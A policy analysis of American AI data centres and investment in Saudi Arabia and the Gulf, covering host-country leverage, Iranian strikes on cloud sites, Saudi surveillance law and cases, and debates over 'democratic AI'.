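Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, CNBC reported in March 2024.

The company later relaxed its position on Gulf money. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed large training clusters in the region because he believed that they, unlike purely financial investment, would give authoritarian governments a hold on the supply chain of a very powerful technology. He conceded that the prospect of further funding would give the investors some soft power.

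Amodei returned to the subject in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that non-democratic governments could expropriate large data centres on their territory and use the AI inside for their own ends. He ranked this danger well below the one from China, because a country that can run frontier models can't necessarily develop them.

In June 2026 The Intercept criticised Anthropic over an investor from Abu Dhabi. Amodei had expected accusations of hypocrisy and argued in his memo that a company can take an investor's money while opposing that investor's control of AI infrastructure.

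The distinction addresses the risk of seizure well, because a government can't seize a data centre outside its territory. It does less to reduce dependence on capital, as Amodei admitted. Anthropic can accept that risk only while it has enough other investors to be able to refuse a Gulf fund's conditions. It also could not apply the distinction to Humain's new fund, which rules out purely financial investment. Anthropic still has an indirect link to Saudi capital, because it rents computing power from SpaceX, in which Humain owns shares.

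### What a host can do with the machines

Brookings identifies three kinds of risk in hosting American AI abroad, besides theft and sabotage: jurisdiction, dependency and physical exposure. A host government can use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. It also gains leverage over a company that depends on its data centres, and that leverage grows with the cost of moving elsewhere. Brookings compares this dependency with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that AI data centres will ever become as concentrated. The data centres could also be attacked, a danger that no agreement with the host can remove.

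Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the Brookings project. Google has a $10 billion partnership with Humain, according to Latitude Media, so it has a commercial interest in the project's conclusions. The August paper, the first of a series, doesn't estimate how likely any of the dangers are. It concludes that they don't necessarily rule out hosting abroad, and that whether to do so depends on the work, the country and the conditions.

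Saudi Arabia's most drastic option would be to take over a data centre, and what it would gain depends on the tenant. A data centre that answers requests for Grok has to hold a copy of the model's weights, so the state might obtain a working frontier model along with the chips to run it. xAI could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and keeping its newest models in the United States. Companies that work with open models have less to lose because anyone can download the weights. One of them is the American startup Reflection AI, whose models Humain will host. The two companies are also discussing a purchase of computing power, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

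Saudi Arabia has strong reasons not to seize an American company's data centre, and there is no known case of it doing so. Washington could refuse replacement chips, and other tenants would probably leave. Humain's plans also depend on outside investors and a New York stock-market listing, and few investors would buy shares in a company that had just seized a customer's computing power. These deterrents would be weaker in a war or a serious break with Washington, when the state might value the computing power more than its reputation.

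More plausibly, Humain could apply quieter pressure by delaying an expansion, raising the rent when a contract ends, or giving another customer priority. Washington is unlikely to stop chip exports over what looks like an ordinary business dispute. Nexithon Technologies argues that whoever controls the grid connections, which the state is financing, can set terms for everyone who depends on them. SpaceX could ignore this kind of pressure, but Together AI might not be able to if its 250 MW in Saudi Arabia becomes a large part of its capacity.

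Saudi Arabia might also try to influence the price of computing worldwide. Marks's *The Landlord Question* describes Saudi interest in a compute exchange that would shape long-term costs, as OPEC does for oil. The comparison has limits, because an oil producer can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, while an idle chip earns nothing and soon becomes outdated. Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, and other suppliers could make up for much of that if it held capacity back.

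### The Iranian strikes

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities during the American military operation against Iran. The drones hit two in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A strike in April damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again, and Iran threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi.

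The attacks disrupted cloud services and made customers reconsider where to keep their work. Amazon and Microsoft explored moving workloads from the UAE and Oman to India and Singapore. Atalan reports that within a couple of weeks, customers had asked about up to 500 MW of data-centre capacity in India. That is slightly more than Saudi Arabia's total capacity in early 2026.

None of these accounts names a Saudi data centre among the sites hit, but the kingdom is still in danger. On 22 October MEED reported that an attack on a Saudi oil field had pushed Brent crude to $112 a barrel. Operators designed data centre security mainly to keep out intruders, so the sites are easier targets than that security suggests. Brookings notes that air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. It also warns that the United States could end up with new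 commitments to defend data centres abroad.

Companies can protect themselves by spreading their work across several sites. Atalan proposes that the Gulf states back up one another's cloud services, with further backups in places such as India and Europe. Backups within the Gulf would help against a strike on one country but much less in a regional war. Spreading the work suits inference better than training, because other sites can take over users' requests more easily than they can replace a large training cluster mid-run.

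The case for locating inference in the region is also stronger, because users get answers faster from a nearby data centre. Training can take place almost anywhere with enough power, so the plan to train future Grok models in Saudi Arabia is harder to justify than the plan to serve Saudi and neighbouring users from there, unless the energy savings are large.

Atalan expected the war to delay Gulf projects and spread them over more locations, but not to end them. Events since then mostly support this. Humain said in September that it was on schedule despite the war, and DataVolt was trying to finish a $1 billion data centre at Neom faster than planned, according to Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*. Together AI signed its deal five months after the first strikes. On the day of MEED's report about the oil field, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s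 first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius would be a tenant at Humain's Neom campus. But customers risk little until the data centres they have signed up for are built, so these deals are better evidence of demand for computing power than of confidence in Saudi security.

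## Saudi law, people's data and the idea of democratic AI

American cloud companies were planning data centres in Saudi Arabia years before the AI partnership, and human rights groups objected to projects by Google, Microsoft and Amazon in turn. They feared a state that jails its critics would gain legal authority over machines holding people's data. The AI deals add to that fear because Saudi data centres will also run models that can read large amounts of text and answer questions for millions of people.

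### Three appeals to cloud companies

Thirty-two organisations and seven individuals signed the first appeal, Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*, in 2021. They asked Google to halt a planned cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area) until it could show publicly how it would prevent abuses. They wanted Google to consult people at risk, publish a summary of its findings, and say which government requests it would refuse. They also objected to Google's partner, the state oil company Aramco, which now owns 49% of Humain.

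In 2023, 18 groups made similar demands of Microsoft in a second appeal with the same main title, Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*. The digital rights organisation Access Now turned to Amazon in 2024, in Access Now's *Bad for human rights and for business*. The companies gave little away in reply, and all three went ahead:

- **Google** answered that an independent human rights assessment had taken place and that it had acted on the results, but did not specify how. Its region in Dammam opened on 15 November 2023, according to a survey of Saudi cloud services by a software company, آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026).
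- **Microsoft** pointed to its general principles for cloud services and asked Human Rights Watch to keep its answers off the record. In August, Microsoft (2026) promised to open its Saudi region in November. On 28 November the company's own list still marked the region "coming soon", as آيفينيكس found.
- **Amazon** sent a reply that Access Now called brief, inadequate and dismissive. Its region was on track to open in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), and it plans up to 50 MW of AI capacity with Humain by 2028.

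Public pressure has had more effect on Microsoft elsewhere. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after an inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its cloud, the company promised closer human rights oversight of national security agencies that use its products. Similar oversight could help if a Saudi security agency rents Microsoft's machines, but it would help less if the Saudi government used its laws to demand another customer's data.

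### How Saudi law reaches stored data

The groups' legal argument starts from the fact that data stored in the kingdom falls under Saudi law. Human Rights Watch is concerned about three sets of rules. The data protection law and its regulations give government agencies sweeping powers to access personal data. The Anti-Cybercrime Law of 2007 makes it a crime to produce, send or store material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Rules for cloud providers require them to remove or block unlawful content when the authorities ask, and to report "without undue delay" anything they discover that may break Saudi law.

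Together, these rules could turn a request for a critic's data into an ordinary criminal inquiry. A company that refused would break the law of the country where its staff and machines are. The groups therefore asked for a published list of requests the companies would reject. Such a list would not change Saudi law, but it would give customers some idea of what a company would do before they decided what to store there.

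In September 2025, a Saudi court used the cybercrime law to sentence Saad Almadi, a 75-year-old Saudi-American, to three years in prison, replacing an earlier 19-year sentence under the counterterrorism law, according to MENA Rights Group's *Saudi-American citizen sentenced again to 3 years in prison*. Neither of the appeals to Google and Microsoft cites a case in which a cloud company in the kingdom handed over data under these rules. That isn't very reassuring, since neither the state nor the company would have much reason to publicise such a case.

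Government access to locally stored data is common around the world, as the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX acknowledges in *Mapping Tech Companies’ Cloud Expansion in the Gulf*. SMEX objects to giving that access to governments with a record of punishing speech. The projects mainly sell services to businesses and public bodies, so opening a cloud region in Dammam does not move everyone's private email there. The people most exposed are the patients, bank customers and app users whose data those organisations choose to keep there, often without telling them.

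### The Twitter spying case

The best-documented case of Saudi spying inside an American technology company involved Twitter's office in San Francisco. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. According to Collins (2026), writing for SCOTUSblog, his job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in return for a $42,000 watch and two payments of $100,000.

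A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one conviction, for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state. The foreign-agent and fraud convictions stand (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The Justice Department had charged a second Twitter employee, who left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him.

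The human rights groups link this spying to the case of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, who worked for the Saudi Red Crescent in Riyadh. He had studied in the United States and ran an anonymous Twitter account critical of the kingdom, according to *Al-Sadhan v. Twitter Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Plainclothes officers arrested him at work on 12 March 2018, and his family heard nothing official for 23 months. Sanad's *Eight Years Since His Arrest… Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan Remains Forcibly Disappeared* (2026) describes electric shocks, beatings and a forced confession. A court sentenced him to 20 years in April 2021. In March 2026 he was still in custody at an unknown location, without contact with his family, according to PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan*.

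It is less certain that the leak from Twitter led to his arrest. He and his sister sued the company, and a federal judge dismissed the claims in February 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *X Beats Claims It Leaked Info to Saudis Leading to User’s Arrest* (2024), the racketeering claim came too late, and the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the company itself joined a conspiracy. Neither reason rules out that a spy on its staff exposed him. According to Pettersson's report for Courthouse News, the judge referred to the FBI's discovery of "a Saudi espionage problem" at the company.

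The case is strong evidence of what Saudi officials were willing to do, but it also weakens the argument about location, since they got Twitter users' data even though the servers were in California. If the data centre were in Saudi Arabia, the state could also issue a legal order instead of paying a bribe, and its police could arrest the staff. Human Rights Watch notes that the authorities arrested a Saudi partner of the consulting firm McKinsey in 2017. Such a case would also be harder to expose, because Abouammo broke American law on American soil, while an engineer in Dammam who obeyed a Saudi court order might break no law.

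### What AI adds to surveillance

Saudi Arabia already punishes people for what they write online, and has not needed advanced AI to do it. In August 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student in Britain, to 34 years in prison solely for her Twitter activity. Two months before her arrest, someone had reported her tweets through a government app called Kollona Amn. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research centre, also found spyware on the phone of a Saudi activist in Canada.

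The warnings about the chip deals are predictions. *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia*, by the rights group Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB), responded to the sale of 18,000 chips agreed in May 2025. ADHRB expected the state to use AI to recognise faces on cameras and identify people from their social media posts, and said Saudi Arabia had only unenforceable guidelines on AI. The concern is reasonable given the country's record, but ADHRB offers no evidence that Humain's chips are meant for this purpose, and many countries used face recognition long before these chips existed.

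Language models make a bigger difference, because they can replace the people who read messages. By a rough calculation, about 80 H100s, under 0.1% of the computing power in Humain's licence, could read every message sent by 35 million people once. This assumes that each person sends 100 messages a day and each message is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 175 billion tokens a day. A small model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to read one token. An H100 working at 40% of its nominal speed performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so it could read 25,000 tokens a second, or about 2.2 billion a day.

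If this is even roughly right, limiting the number of chips can do almost nothing to prevent mass surveillance of text, because Saudi Arabia could rent 80 chips or buy older ones. Access to the messages is harder to get. Encrypted apps block it, though cloud regions may make it easier. The privacy campaigners were therefore right to concentrate on data, and export licences are a poor tool against this danger unless their conditions restrict what buyers do with the chips.

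### What chatbots tell people

The Gulf Centre for Human Rights warned in July 2025 that language models influence how people understand current events and could produce smear campaigns against activists. Its article, *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025), wrongly describes Humain as leasing data centres from xAI, rather than the other way round, but its main point doesn't depend on that detail.

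The state has the most direct influence over Humain's own model, ALLaM, because officials could have it avoid a subject or favour the government's account without pressuring a foreign company. Under a partnership from August 2026, Microsoft will offer ALLaM through its own platforms, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية (2026). This gives Humain a way to reach more users, and a business in another country could build a service on ALLaM without its users knowing that a state company trained the model.

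Humain and xAI announced in November 2025 that they would deploy Grok across Saudi Arabia, but xAI trains the model and decides how it behaves. The government could still ask for a local version that declines certain questions, and it would have bargaining power as both landlord and customer. Outsiders could test for this without help from either company by putting the same questions about the crown prince, al-Sadhan or the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi to the Saudi and American versions, in Arabic and English, and repeating them after every update.

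### Users outside the kingdom

The two governments want Saudi sites to serve "global demand", so these sites may also process requests from people abroad. Cloud storage customers normally choose the region where their data is kept, but a chatbot company usually decides which data centre answers a question, and the user has no way of knowing. The data centre must also decrypt a request to answer it, so encrypting data in transit and storage doesn't remove the risk entirely. Special hardware can shield data during processing, and companies can keep conversation records in another country.

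For most foreign users the danger is small, because Saudi Arabia has no interest in them and can't arrest them. Saudi exiles are the obvious exception. So are people who visit the kingdom or have family there:

- Saudi authorities held Fahd Ramadan, who has Yemeni and Dutch nationality, for more than a year and a half without trial over alleged WhatsApp messages criticising the crown prince, according to Sanad's *Release of Fahd Ramadan After a Year and a Half*.
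- Ahmed al-Doush, a British analyst at Bank of America, was on his way home from a family visit when officers arrested him at Riyadh airport in August 2024. He is serving five years over his use of social media, as described in an appeal for his release, Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia*.

Neither account suggests that a technology company exposed the men, but both show that a foreign passport offers limited protection inside the country. People also tell chatbots things they would never post in public, so a leaked conversation could be more dangerous than a tweet.

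Saudi regulators proposed a draft law in April 2025 that would allow "data embassies", where a foreign country's law would apply to data stored in the kingdom. This would address the legal orders that the rights groups fear if Saudi courts respected it, but it would not stop spies. An AI company could do more by promising to process requests in Saudi Arabia only for customers who had chosen to have them processed there.

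### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

American companies and officials often justify building AI abroad by saying that it will spread democratic values. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made this the theme of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that it launched in May 2025. The company defined democratic AI as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

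Two weeks later OpenAI announced the programme's first partnership, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI reconciled this partnership with the idea of democratic AI mainly by stressing its coordination with the US government, which it had already described as the best partner for advancing democratic AI. On this view, a project can be democratic because of who builds the technology and who approves it, whatever the host's political system.

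The same reasoning would cover Saudi Arabia, where, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), OpenAI's open models already run in local data centres. But OpenAI's third example fits badly there, because Saudi Arabia's rulers have used spyware, informers and an employee of an American company to control their critics. To uphold this principle, a programme would need contract terms that forbid such uses and a way to detect violations.

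### Carnegie's case for building in democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a stricter idea of democratic AI, in which it matters where the AI is hosted as well as who builds it. In *The Compute Coalition*, they argue that countries that host computing power will have a substantial say over which safety tests models undergo, which values they contain and which uses are allowed. They also expect authoritarian governments to handle dangerous AI worse than democratic ones. One of their examples is Chernobyl, which happened under a system that suppressed dissent and discouraged people from reporting bad news.

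Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with Saudi Arabia and the UAE while building most of the new capacity with a loose coalition of democracies. The obvious objection is that autocracies build faster and have more money to spend. On money, Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

To assess the effect of speed, they modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, covering construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue over twelve years. A one-year delay costs the US data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, which is more than the cost of doubling its electricity price ($441 million) or losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million). The UAE ranks first because a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States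 and 42 in Germany. With a one-year delay, the United States falls from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

The model leaves out Saudi Arabia, so it can't show whether the kingdom shares the UAE's advantage. But it suggests that cheap energy is a weaker reason to build there than Saudi officials imply. If doubling the price of power costs $441 million, free power would save about the same amount, which is less than the cost of a year's delay. Saudi Arabia would have to compete on speed, and its Oxagon site is already behind the original plan.

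The UAE's lead is also fragile. Its site is worth only 3.5% more than the American one, before accounting for the war with Iran. In a scenario with a one-year delay, higher construction costs and expensive war insurance, the UAE drops to sixth. The authors call these estimates highly uncertain, but Saudi Arabia faces the same kind of risk. Democracies could therefore compete with the Gulf by approving projects and grid connections faster, without matching its subsidies.

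### Who decides a model's values?

The claim that host countries shape AI's values is the weakest part of Carnegie's argument when an American company trains the model. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, later training that rewards some answers over others, and its operator's standing instructions. Engineers can set all three from California while the chips run in Saudi Arabia. Even Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that hosting doesn't automatically bring control.

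A data centre's location has little to do with whether the AI it runs is democratic. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. One person with the right access had altered what Grok told the public, without retraining it. Training a model in Texas doesn't make it democratic either, since American voters have no more say over Grok's instructions than Saudi subjects do.

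A host has more influence over how companies offer a model locally. It can require them to block content, demand a special version as a condition of a contract, or insist on its own tests. If it obtained the weights, it could retrain the model to suit itself, as it already can with open models. So Carnegie's claim holds for ALLaM and for services inside Saudi Arabia. It is much less convincing for the version of Grok that people use in other countries, unless SpaceXAI comes to depend on Saudi Arabia enough to make concessions elsewhere.

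### Better than the Chinese alternative?

Supporters of the partnership reply that the realistic alternative is Chinese AI, which would be worse for Saudi users. This argument has some merit. American companies publish figures on government requests for data, and they face scrutiny from journalists, shareholders and courts at home. Abouammo went to prison because American prosecutors pursued him. A Chinese court seems unlikely to imprison an employee who had helped a friendly government.

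American systems have not replaced Chinese ones in the kingdom. Phenomenal World reports that Aramco runs models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its Dammam data centres. American companies' openness at home also offers little protection if they keep their human rights assessments of Saudi Arabia private.

Engagement might also moderate the Saudi government over time. Courts have cut some sentences, including Almadi's from 19 years to three and al-Doush's from ten to five. Both men have Western citizenship, so diplomatic pressure may have helped them, but nothing connects the reductions with chips or data centres. Al-Sadhan, a Saudi citizen, has not visibly benefited from Google's three years of operating in the kingdom.

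The charge that "democratic" is a commercial label is therefore largely fair, given how the companies currently use the word. It helps them win approval in Washington but commits them to little that a Saudi user could enforce or an outsider could check. OpenAI's definition could support stricter commitments. A company applying it in Saudi Arabia could publish the uses it forbids, the number of government requests it receives, and any changes it makes to its models for the Saudi market.
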